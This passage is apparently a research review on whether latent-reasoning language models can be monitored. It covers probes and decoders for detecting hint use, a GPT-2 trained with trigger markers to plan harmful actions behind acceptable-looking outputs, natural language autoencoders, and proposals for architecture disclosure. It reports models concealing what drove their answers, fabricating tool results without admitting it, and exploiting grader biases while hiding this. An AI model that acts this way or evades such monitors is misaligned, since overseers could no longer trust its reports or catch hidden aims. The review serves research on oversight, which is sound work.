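Projected tokens didn't help on ECQA. For CODI they were mostly words like "typically" and "especially", and for SIM-CoT mostly fragments such as "h" and "b". Written reasoning didn't help much either. Text monitors scored higher on the latent models with no reasoning to read (0.78 and 0.79) than on the model that wrote out its reasoning (0.68). The models relied on hints at different rates, so small differences in score mean little, but written reasoning clearly had no advantage here.

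### Why SIM-CoT's decoder didn't help

On GSM8K, the decoder raised the monitor's score only from 0.81 to 0.83 for SIM-CoT, even though SIM-CoT's training ties each thought to one written step, which should make its thoughts easier to monitor.

The decoded steps were often useless. For a problem about buying ice cream and milk at a discount, the decoder wrote "2\*2=4" and then "4\*0.5=2" five times, while the model gave the hinted answer, 6. The equations are correct and readable, but they don't explain the answer. On ECQA the decoder collapsed. When asked where the US keeps its gold reserve, the model answered "Fort Knox", but all six thoughts decoded to sentences about people and a vacation in a house.

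The decoder seems to lose information on maths, because vocabulary projection of the same thoughts scored higher (0.89 against 0.83). Projection gives the monitor ten candidates per thought, including numbers that the model may have considered and dropped, whereas the decoder outputs a single equation. The decoder's training target may also be a problem. The decoder learns to write the step from the reference solution, and the researchers kept this loss while training the model to follow hints, so the training doesn't reward the decoder for showing that the model took its answer from the hint.

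On ECQA the thoughts may contain little information, since latent models can often answer such questions just as well without them, as Ferreira and colleagues note. The decoder may also have had too little training, because the models had only 7,598 ECQA questions, compared with about 386,000 maths problems. Neither explanation fully accounts for why the probe, which reads the answer tokens, scored lower on SIM-CoT (0.78) than on CODI (0.91).

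### What the probes may be detecting

Probes on the answer tokens did best in most comparisons, which suggests that latent reasoning needn't make a model harder to monitor. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent.

These scores don't show that the probes relied on the model's reasoning. Their highest score on ECQA, 0.94, was for the model that doesn't reason. A reliant case is by definition one that the model would have got wrong without the hint, so a probe could score well by detecting signs that the question was too hard for the model. The monitors given only the question and the answer probably did something similar. They scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on maths, far above exact match, without access to reasoning or activations. A probe that relied on difficulty might be no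 use if the hint were wrong, or if the model copied a hint it didn't need.

The researchers also trained probes on the reasoning without the answer tokens. On maths, these probes mostly did better than text monitors for the latent models and worse for written reasoning. The latent thoughts therefore hold some information about hint use, some of which is lost when they are turned into words.

The probes also didn't always work on new questions. On SIQA, SIM-CoT's probe dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing and worse than exact match (0.63). CODI's fell from 0.91 to 0.74. Probes on the models that reasoned in words or not at all lost only 0.05 or 0.06, so the larger drops don't reflect a general weakness of probes on this kind of question. On maths, no probe lost more than 0.05.

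The written reasoning in this comparison was also a weak baseline. A 1-billion-parameter model that writes only equations can't write that it is following the user's suggestion, as larger reasoning models often do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a monitor reading only the final answers of such models misses 55.4% of the cases in which their written thinking acknowledges a misleading hint. If those models reasoned in vectors, an overseer would lose these acknowledgments, and Ferreira and colleagues' experiment can't show whether a probe would make up for the loss.

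### A model trained to misbehave on cue

A hint is at least visible in the prompt, but reasoning that heads towards something harmful is harder to detect when the model's output looks fine. In *Ulterior Motives*, Sharan Ramjee built a small model that reasons this way, so that the correct verdict would be known for every run.

Ramjee used Coconut's staged training to teach GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to respond to 12,000 short social scenarios, such as one in which someone owes a friend money. Each scenario came with an acceptable action, a harmful action, and considerate and selfish lines of reasoning written by GPT-4o. Two special markers in the prompt determined which reasoning and action the model trained on. With only the arming marker, it trained on the selfish reasoning but still ended with the acceptable action. The release marker alone changed nothing. With both markers, the model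 trained on the selfish reasoning and the harmful action.

| Markers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Acceptable outputs in testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Considerate | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Selfish | 91.7% |
| Release only | Considerate | 93.8% |
| Both | Selfish | 12.4% |

A monitor that reads outputs can barely distinguish the second row from the first, since the outputs look much the same in both. Ramjee calls a model's state armed if adding the release marker would make the model choose the harmful action. Researchers can therefore identify armed runs without interpreting the vectors.

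The probe is a separate logistic regression for each of the model's six thoughts, z:

p(armed) = σ(w · z + b)

Here w and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability. Ramjee trained the probe to separate runs with both markers from runs with only the release marker, then tested it on runs with only the arming marker and runs with neither. Training it on armed and unarmed runs in general could have taught it to recognize the markers. With this split, the release marker appears in both training groups and in neither test group, so it can't help the probe. The outputs differ between the training groups but not between the test groups, so a probe that had only learned to predict harmful outputs couldn't tell the test groups apart.

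From the first thought, the probe classified 89.4% of the test runs correctly, with an AUROC of 0.951. Performance then fell with each thought.

| Thought | Accuracy in the main results | Armed runs caught, out of 1,000 | False alarms, out of 1,000 | Accuracy implied by these counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.4% | 887 | 94 | 89.7% |
| 2 | 84.7% | 839 | 92 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 774 | 91 | 84.2% |
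| 4 | 71.2% | 702 | 90 | 80.6% |
| 5 | 64.8% | 631 | 86 | 77.3% |
| 6 | 58.3% | 563 | 83 | 74.0% |

The two sets of accuracy figures should match, but the gap between them grows to almost 16 points by the sixth thought. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Accuracy declines in both sets, so the finding that the signal is strongest at the start is more reliable than any particular figure for the later thoughts.

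Averaging all six thoughts before applying a probe gave only 68.7%. With only a few thoughts, and the signal concentrated in the first, a monitor that averages would lose most of the signal. Averaging is often a sensible precaution elsewhere. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for instance, describes probes that check a language model's output as it is written and average their scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token doesn't raise an alarm.

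### A harmful plan or a trace of the marker?

Ramjee interprets the decline as "plan then suppress", meaning that the model begins with harmful reasoning and then corrects course before it answers. The vectors' positions fit this account. The first thought of an armed run is closer to runs with both markers (cosine similarity 0.9987) than to runs with none (0.9952). The sixth thought is closer to runs with none (0.9991) than to runs with both (0.9948).

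But the arming marker is present in every positive case, in both training and testing. The probe may have learned to detect a trace that the marker leaves in the thoughts, whether or not they contain anything like a harmful plan. This would produce the same results, because the trace would be strongest in the first thought, which comes soonest after the prompt, and could fade as the model settles on an ordinary answer.

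The release marker provides a partial check. Alone, it left the thoughts almost unchanged, with a similarity of at least 0.9998 to runs without markers, so a marker doesn't automatically leave a trace. But the model had learned that the release marker means nothing by itself, while it needed to keep track of the arming marker. A better control would be a third marker that changed something harmless, such as the style of the answer. If the probe did not respond to that marker, the evidence for a harmful plan would be stronger. Changing the first thought and checking whether the behaviour changed would also help, but Ramjee leaves such interventions to future work.

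The experiment shows that a simple probe can detect a hidden condition in a model's thoughts that doesn't show in its output, without anyone translating the vectors. This is useful even if the probe detects only the trigger, because an overseer would want to know that a model had been triggered. It would be less useful against a model that developed harmful aims by itself, with no trigger for the probe to detect.

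False alarms would also be a problem in practice. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs are armed. At the rates for the first thought, the probe would catch about 89 of them and raise about 9,400 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 107 would be real. An overseer could set a stricter threshold, but would then miss more armed runs.

### Labels, scale and new data

Both experiments used tiny models and trained the behaviour into them, which may leave a cleaner signal than behaviour that arises on its own. The monitors also learned from labelled examples of the behaviour they were meant to catch. Ferreira and colleagues could label every run because they could repeat it without the hint, and Ramjee knew which markers were in each prompt. An overseer who doesn't know what a model might be hiding can't produce such labels.

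Work on ordinary language models shows that probes can perform worse outside the data they were trained on. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for unsafe prompts had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on one dataset, against 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. On an independent dataset, their AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64 for a text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

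*False Sense of Security* (2025) found one reason for such failures. When researchers kept the structure of malicious prompts but removed the harmful meaning, the models' hidden states still clustered with those for the originals. A probe trained on malicious prompts can score well by recognizing their format, much as Ramjee's probe might be recognizing a marker.

A probe may also add little to what an overseer can already see from the model's behaviour. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested internal monitors on 15 models and found that the monitors caught fewer harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did. Probes are more promising in armed runs, where the model's behaviour gives no warning.

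Larger models won't necessarily be harder to monitor. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes a method that uses a lie detector to choose which training responses trusted reviewers should check. As the models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, undetected deception fell from 34% to 14%. But this method was also brittle, because the detector could flag more honest responses than reviewers could check when its training data differed from the data it was applied to.

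Training a model against an internal probe can also weaken the probe, because the model may learn to keep the behaviour and change the activations that revealed it.

### Written reasoning with more hidden computation

Looped models still write a chain of thought, so researchers can test whether their extra hidden computation makes that chain less informative. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested this on Ouro, a family of small looped models that can run with different numbers of loops. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt presents the correct answer as the user's guess, and in the other three it contains a condition the model should take into account. The monitor has to find an explicit sign in the reasoning that the model used this information.

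The clearest effect appeared when the researchers told the model to conceal what had driven its answer. They scored the monitor with Guan and colleagues' lenient measure of sensitivity. When the 1.4-billion-parameter model went from its default four loops to eight, the score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The score stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. In some examples, the model with more loops worked the problem out and mentioned the user's guess only as a separate check, or not at all.

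Changes in accuracy didn't explain the drop, since they had almost no correlation with changes in the monitoring score (−0.126) across tasks, models and types of instruction. Still, the logic result rests on at most 50 questions, and eight loops is twice what the model normally uses. Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were generally harder to monitor. More hidden computation seems to make concealment easier on some tasks, at least when the model is asked to conceal something.

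### Sentence-space models remain untested

No one appears to have published a comparable test, with a known behaviour, a monitor and a score, on a sentence-space model. *Using Base LCM to Monitor LLMs* uses the LCM as the monitor, predicting another language model's paragraphs to spot harmful ones early, so it isn't a test of this kind.

Some of the necessary parts already exist. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) trained a small classifier to detect toxic language from SONAR vectors without decoding them. It did about as well as an established text classifier on the seven languages that classifier covers. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) applied the same classifier to vectors from Meta's newer embedding space. Its AUROC over 30 languages rose from 0.787 to 0.839, and further tuning raised it to 0.845. A version trained on only English and Spanish still reached 0.793, so an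 overseer might need labelled examples in just one or two languages.

Such a classifier should work on an LCM's predicted vectors to the extent that they resemble the vectors of real sentences, though nobody seems to have checked. It also judges one sentence at a time, and *Omnilingual MT* acknowledges that this can miss toxicity that depends on several sentences. Hint use is hard to detect for the same reason, because "The answer is 60" reads the same whether the model calculated the figure or copied it.

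Monitors in Ferreira and colleagues' maths tests got around this by comparing the working with the answer. Doing the same from SONAR vectors alone looks difficult. In *Investigating Internal Representations of Correctness*, a project of about a week, probes on SONAR vectors recognized working code with 96% accuracy and grammatical sentences with 93%. But they distinguished correct additions from incorrect ones only 76% of the time, and did worse than chance on subtraction and multiplication. An overseer could instead decode the steps into text and check the sums there, but SONAR's trouble with exact numbers would cause false alarms. For example, a decoder that turned 1,200 into 1,020 would create a mismatch that wasn't in the model's reasoning.

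Hwang and colleagues' sentence-space models would be a better place to start, because their decoder reproduces maths steps almost perfectly and the models already handle GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. In Discretized mode, where the model reads back its own decoded sentences, the results for written reasoning should carry over fairly directly. Running the same hint test in Continuous mode would show whether monitoring gets worse when the model no longer has to pass its reasoning through the words the overseer reads.

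## Language models trained to describe internal vectors

Coconut's continuous thoughts have no sentence decoder, and vocabulary projection can only list single tokens. An overseer could train a second language model to describe these vectors in full sentences. The second model receives the vector as input in place of a word's embedding. The main studies tested this method on ordinary language models, so their results are only indirect evidence about how well it would work on latent reasoning.

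### Asking questions about a vector

LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about an activation. The activation comes from a conversation in which an earlier instruction determines the right answer. For example, if a user has asked an assistant for logical paradoxes about quantum mechanics, the model learns to answer that the assistant engages the user with such paradoxes. Activation oracles build on this method by first training the model on other tasks, such as reproducing the words just before the activation. An overseer could then ask the model whether a continuous thought contains an answer from a leaked answer key.

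An oracle asked a direct question can guess the answer from the question itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on a single, narrow set of questions and found that simple rewordings shifted their scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently invented a rationale about a memorable brand name. Training an oracle also requires known facts about each activation, and researchers know few such facts about continuous thoughts.

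### Describing a vector and rebuilding it

The paper's main subject is the natural language autoencoder, which needs no questions or correct answers. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. The better it does, the more of the vector's information the description must have contained. Training repeats four steps:

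1. Run the model under study on some text and record its hidden state h at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Scale h to a length of 1.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word's embedding. The prompt asks for four or five snippets of text describing the vector.
3. Give the description to the reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off after the same layer. A learned linear adjustment turns its last hidden state into a reconstruction, ĥ.
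4. Measure the squared error and update both models to reduce it:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because word choices are discrete and can't be adjusted by small amounts, as numbers can. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. If three descriptions lead to reconstruction errors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, training makes the one with the 0.2 error more likely and the one with the 0.4 error less likely.

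Unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read text cut off at random points and write what a language model might be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the summaries. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to this style.

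They measure success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The first stage of training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders 0.6 to 0.8.

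The loss doesn't reward readable text. Without the summaries, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose, so the two models were evidently exchanging information in a form people couldn't read. The researchers looked for subtler codes in the finished versions by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, which is good evidence that the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

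### Starting from the vector instead of the sentence

SONAR and natural language autoencoders run the same kind of loop in opposite directions:

sentence encoder and decoder: text → vector → text

natural language autoencoder: vector → text → vector

SONAR's training can compare its output with a human sentence, but continuous thoughts don't come from a sentence encoder, so they have no original sentence to compare against. An autoencoder can start from any vector a model produces and learn to describe it in text and reconstruct it from that text. Unlike vec2text, it therefore needs no existing encoder.

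Starting from the vector also changes how training treats omissions. Training a sentence decoder to write "3 × 400 = 1200" doesn't reward it for mentioning that the vector also contains a trace of the answer key. A verbalizer could improve its reconstruction by mentioning the trace, but the incentive is weak if the trace is small. If the trace accounts for 2% of the variance, mentioning it would raise the FVE from 0.70 to at most 0.72, and using those words to describe something else may raise it more.

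The drawback is that no human-written sentence serves as a reference for the description. The summaries and the penalty keep the description in fluent English, but they don't guarantee that it is true.

### Finding what a model leaves unsaid

Some of the best evidence for these descriptions concerns the source of a model's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. A separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this account.

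They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. As Claude began the second line of a couplet about a carrot, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse (and "habit" to "house"), rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation:

change = reconstructor(edited description) − reconstructor(original description)

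When steered strongly enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

In a larger test, an automated auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of its grading system and hide that it was doing so. With an autoencoder, the auditor could find the root cause without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The result depended on the layer, as the text from an autoencoder for a later layer often included particular biases but never the grading system behind them.

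### False details

The descriptions get many details wrong. For a text about a Korean-language event that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the description placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. They also found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking specific claims against the original text.

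An overseer of latent reasoning would find this advice hard to follow. A model with six continuous thoughts gives the overseer few neighbouring positions to compare and no original text of the reasoning to check against. Verbalizers also tend to get wrong the kind of detail that matters most in a reasoning step, such as the 1,200 in the problem about John.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true statements about the text and penalized false ones. When they used this reward from the start of training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. It described the Korean-language event as an "academic event or presentation", probably at a university, which is accurate but much less useful.

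### Latent knowledge, hints and silent fabrication

Mossing also worked on the original method. The follow-up study, published in November 2026, used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for three tests that resemble an auditor's work.

The first tested whether descriptions reveal things the model has picked up but can't report. The researchers gave Qwen blog posts, old books and essays, some by English learners, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. Under almost all of the 32 phrasings tested, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This suggests that a verbalizer can recover information that a model wouldn't put in a written chain of thought, though Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with the descriptions.

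The second test was closer to Ferreira and colleagues' experiment on hints. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the right option, followed by one with the square on a wrong option. The researchers reran the cases where Qwen got the last question wrong, this time without the misleading square, to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to distinguish errors caused by the square from other errors, based on a description of Qwen's activation at that square. The researchers matched the two groups for difficulty, so the judge couldn't succeed just by spotting hard questions, as Ferreira and colleagues' probes may have done.

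Scores on this test improved early in training and then levelled off, and better versions of the autoencoder didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite *Would this change your answer?*, which found that several tools for reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

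In the third test, Qwen had to look up a fact or check a status using a broken tool. The researchers kept the cases where it invented a result and didn't admit it. Some descriptions of these passages contained phrases that suggested fabrication, such as "mock license records", while only about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts did. Averaging the activations across the whole invented passage strengthened the signal. In Ramjee's armed model, averaging weakened it, so an overseer needs to know roughly how widely the evidence is spread.

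#### More training can make the tool worse

All the scores that Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose sharply over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Between rounds 100 and 500, the reconstructions kept improving, but two scores fell. One was for identifying the historical period of a book. The other was for describing how Qwen had solved a maths problem when it had to answer without writing out any working.

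The second decline is a bad sign for reading latent reasoning, because that test resembled it most. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer has limited room, and that details useful for rebuilding the vector gradually displace details useful to an auditor. A developer who judged the tool by its FVE alone would keep training without noticing the decline.

Even a high score on the maths test would be hard to interpret. The judge received the problem and Qwen's answer, and checked only whether a description mentioned a plausible technique, so a verbalizer could pass by guessing a technique from the type of problem.

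### Identifying a vector without explaining it

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, treats an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the vector. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is the wrong test, because a description can contain enough information to identify a vector and still be wrong about what the vector does.

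They imagine a description that first lists words an activation responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then claims that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new words shifted the rebuilt vector. Changing the activation and observing the model's behaviour could show which claim is true.

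Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' data provide some support for this. When they deleted claims about the text one at a time, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim on a related topic hurt more than removing an unrelated one, so a false claim can improve the reconstruction just by being on a related topic. They didn't run this test on claims about the model's reasoning.

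Editing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the poem, which suggests that the descriptions are at least partly right about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words matter, but they think the evidence comes from steering the model and seeing what it wrote, and that the reconstruction score adds nothing to it.

The problem is worse when no such check is available. In 10 of 16 standard evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected one. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as it would if the suspicion were real, but the same would happen if the activation merely registered artificial-sounding prompts. Nobody can directly observe the suspicion or a hidden plan to deceive.

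The argument shows that a good reconstruction isn't evidence for a claim about purpose. It doesn't show that such claims are usually false, and the fabrication test suggests that some are informative.

### Trying the argument on a concept embedding

Suppose the problem about John comes with a leaked answer key that wrongly lists 80, and a sentence-space model's first vector decodes to "Three books of 400 pages make 1,200 pages". Encoding that sentence gives back almost the same vector, so the sentence is an excellent description by the reconstruction test. But it doesn't include what the model does with the 1,200. The reader has to infer that, and will probably assume that the model will divide by 20.

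A verbalizer might supply it in writing:

- "The total is 1,200 pages, which the model will divide by 20."
- "The total is 1,200 pages, which the model will ignore in favour of the answer key."

If the vector contains only the total, either description could be used to reconstruct it about equally well. The vector might also be identical in a run where the model does the division and a run where it copies the key, because the runs could differ only in later steps. A verbalizer that reads only this vector then could not describe both runs correctly, however long it was trained. It might do better with a contextual embedding, which draws on the whole question and may already contain part of the plan.

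Šekrst and Geld propose a check, based on the rabbit experiment, that an overseer could adapt. The overseer would change the part of the description that concerns purpose, rebuild a vector from each version, and compare the two. If the vectors are the same, the score does not support the claim about purpose. If they differ, the overseer would add the difference to the model's vector and see whether the answer changes from 60 to 80.

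The number also needs checking, and in a sentence-space model it is easy to swap because the encoder can turn a sentence that says 1,000 pages instead of 1,200 into a vector. If using that vector changed the answer to 50, the model could evidently use a total inserted at that point, though it might not have been using the original 1,200.

### Use in production monitors

In the December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that translating models' internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic now uses it in production to monitor its own models, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Part of the motivation is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic therefore expects written chains of thought to become less informative,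 even in models that still produce them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizers write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) partly solve this problem in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. On three of four datasets, describing only 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the conversation, kept 95.8% of the success rate from describing them all. The problem hardly arises for a model with six continuous thoughts, since describing all of them would take about 3,000 tokens.

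### Would the results carry over to latent reasoning?

Coconut and CODI models start out as ordinary language models, so it matters how well an autoencoder works after its target model is trained further. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied existing autoencoders to retrained versions of four models. After light retraining, reconstruction held up well for three of them, but for Llama 3.3 70B the FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the new behaviour. The original autoencoder for Qwen2.5 became unusable after the model was trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

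The descriptions can also stay informative. Torrielli and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Unmodified verbalizers named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Where three models with different secrets read identical text, the verbalizers named the right secret at 12% to 25% of positions and a wrong one at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the verbalizers must have got the word from the activations.

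However, learning to reason in vectors may change a model in a different way. These autoencoders learned from activations produced while a model was reading text, whereas a continuous thought often follows other thoughts. A continuous thought is also a final-layer state, and most of the autoencoders were built for an earlier layer. An overseer could at least measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs a model's thoughts, because calculating the FVE requires only the vectors, not correct descriptions of them. A low FVE would be a reason to distrust the autoencoder's descriptions.

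Retraining the autoencoder on thoughts should help. The reinforcement learning stage needs only vectors, so it could run on thoughts directly. The first stage is harder because it needs a summary of each vector, and the written step that a thought replaced may not describe that thought. It would be safer to do the first stage on ordinary text and introduce thoughts only afterwards.

Even then, the verbalizer could draw its own conclusions from a vector's contents, because it is a full language model. If a thought contained only the 3 and the 400 from John's problem, the verbalizer might multiply them and report 1,200, a step the monitored model had never taken. Such a mistake would look convincing, unlike the irrelevant equations that SIM-CoT's decoder often wrote on hinted questions.

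## Proposals for keeping model reasoning open to oversight

As of December 2026, no widely used model is publicly known to reason in concept embeddings or continuous thoughts. The leading models still write out their reasoning, and the current dispute is about how much reasoning they can do between written tokens. Most proposals therefore aim to influence designs that developers haven't yet adopted at scale.

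### What developers disclose

The dispute began with OpenAI's Astra. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a press report in which an anonymous source said that Astra uses a looped Transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied in a post that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny the looping, and when Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred back to the post.

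Pachocki meant this as reassurance, because GPT-4 could do little without writing things down. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) are less reassured in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, noting that open models have barely become deeper since GPT-4, so a doubling would equal years of ordinary growth. OpenAI's previous models may also have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

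OpenAI discloses more about test results than about architecture. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, with tests under ordinary and adversarial conditions and an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI has also published data on how a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, relates to what it can do without written reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) proposes that every leading developer publish such data, because models that predict text better also tend to solve more problems without written reasoning.

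Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma may be the released model closest to a latent reasoner. It drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated steps, passing continuous vectors along with the draft from each step to the next.

### The case for staying with text

Korbak and colleagues, some of whom are now arguing about Astra, recommended in 2025 that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them in decisions about training and release. They also recommended that developers who went ahead with an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought explain the decision in the model's system card. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was a co-author of the 2025 recommendations.

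The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, gives more direct advice in its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). All else being equal, it wants developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long calculations "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". It says such methods could one day replace or even exceed chain-of-thought monitoring but don't yet.

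Neither document proposes banning latent reasoning. The brief describes the loss of monitorability as a significant drawback that other considerations could outweigh. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a firm commitment to today's chains of thought could rule out a safer approach, such as training a model's reasoning steps directly. This makes the recommendations easy for developers to accept, but outsiders can't tell whether a developer is following them unless they know what it has built.

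### Reporting the architecture without revealing it

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) tries to solve that problem. Redwood, an AI safety organization, asks companies to do three things:

- Regularly report how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, and whether their models can communicate with one another in vectors.
- Share their evidence on monitorability, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own tests.
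- Publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would change their minds, and how they trade monitorability against performance.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Including prototypes matters because a company can abandon one more easily than a finished product. Outside evaluators could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, without needing to see the architecture. The company could publish only how its models' depth compared with that of an open model.

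Redwood proposes testing whether a model can pursue a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, which goes further than checking whether it happens to reveal its reasoning. Testers would first use a simple prompt, then an optimized one, and finally test the model after training it to evade detection. The training would help guard against a model that deliberately does badly on the test.

### Opaque serial depth

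Redwood's suggested measure comes from *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind. They wanted to measure how long a chain of calculation a model can carry out with no readable intermediate step. Counting layers wouldn't work well, because there is no agreed definition of a layer.

They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, each of which either combines two numbers or transforms one. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Operations that can run side by side don't add to it. The depth of a network f is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it:

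depth(f) = minimum, over circuits that compute f, of the longest path

The circuit's size has to stay within a polynomial of the number of parameters, since otherwise a giant lookup table could replace almost any calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues then mark certain points in the computation as readable, such as the tokens in a chain of thought:

opaque serial depth = maximum, over readable points u, of the depth of computing u from earlier readable points

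Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- First hidden layer: multiply the input by a weight (1) and set negative results to zero (1), for a depth of 2.
- Second hidden layer: multiply the four incoming numbers by weights (1), add them in pairs (2) and set negative results to zero (1), for a depth of 4.
- Output: multiply four numbers (1) and add them in pairs (2), for a depth of 3.

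The total of 9 is an upper bound, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Suppose the network runs three times, with each output becoming the next input. If an overseer can read the numbers passed between runs, the opaque serial depth is still at most 9. If not, the bound rises to 27.

Real models are much deeper. For Gemma 3, a family of open models, the bound is 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so a model 27 times larger is only 2.6 times deeper. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the smaller model's depth.

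Continuous thoughts have a much larger effect, because each one adds another pass through the whole network:

opaque serial depth ≈ number of continuous thoughts × depth of one pass

If the smallest Gemma 3 reasoned in six unreadable thoughts, its depth would be about 27,000, more than twice the depth of the largest version when it writes its reasoning in words. A thousand thoughts would multiply the depth by a thousand.

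Depth measures how much hidden calculation an architecture allows, not how much a model does or whether any of it is harmful. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the measure overrates DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model whose depth comes largely from long sequences of operations that each take very little compute. But evaluators can calculate depth before training begins, when a developer can still choose a different design.

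### Does a decodable vector count as a readable step?

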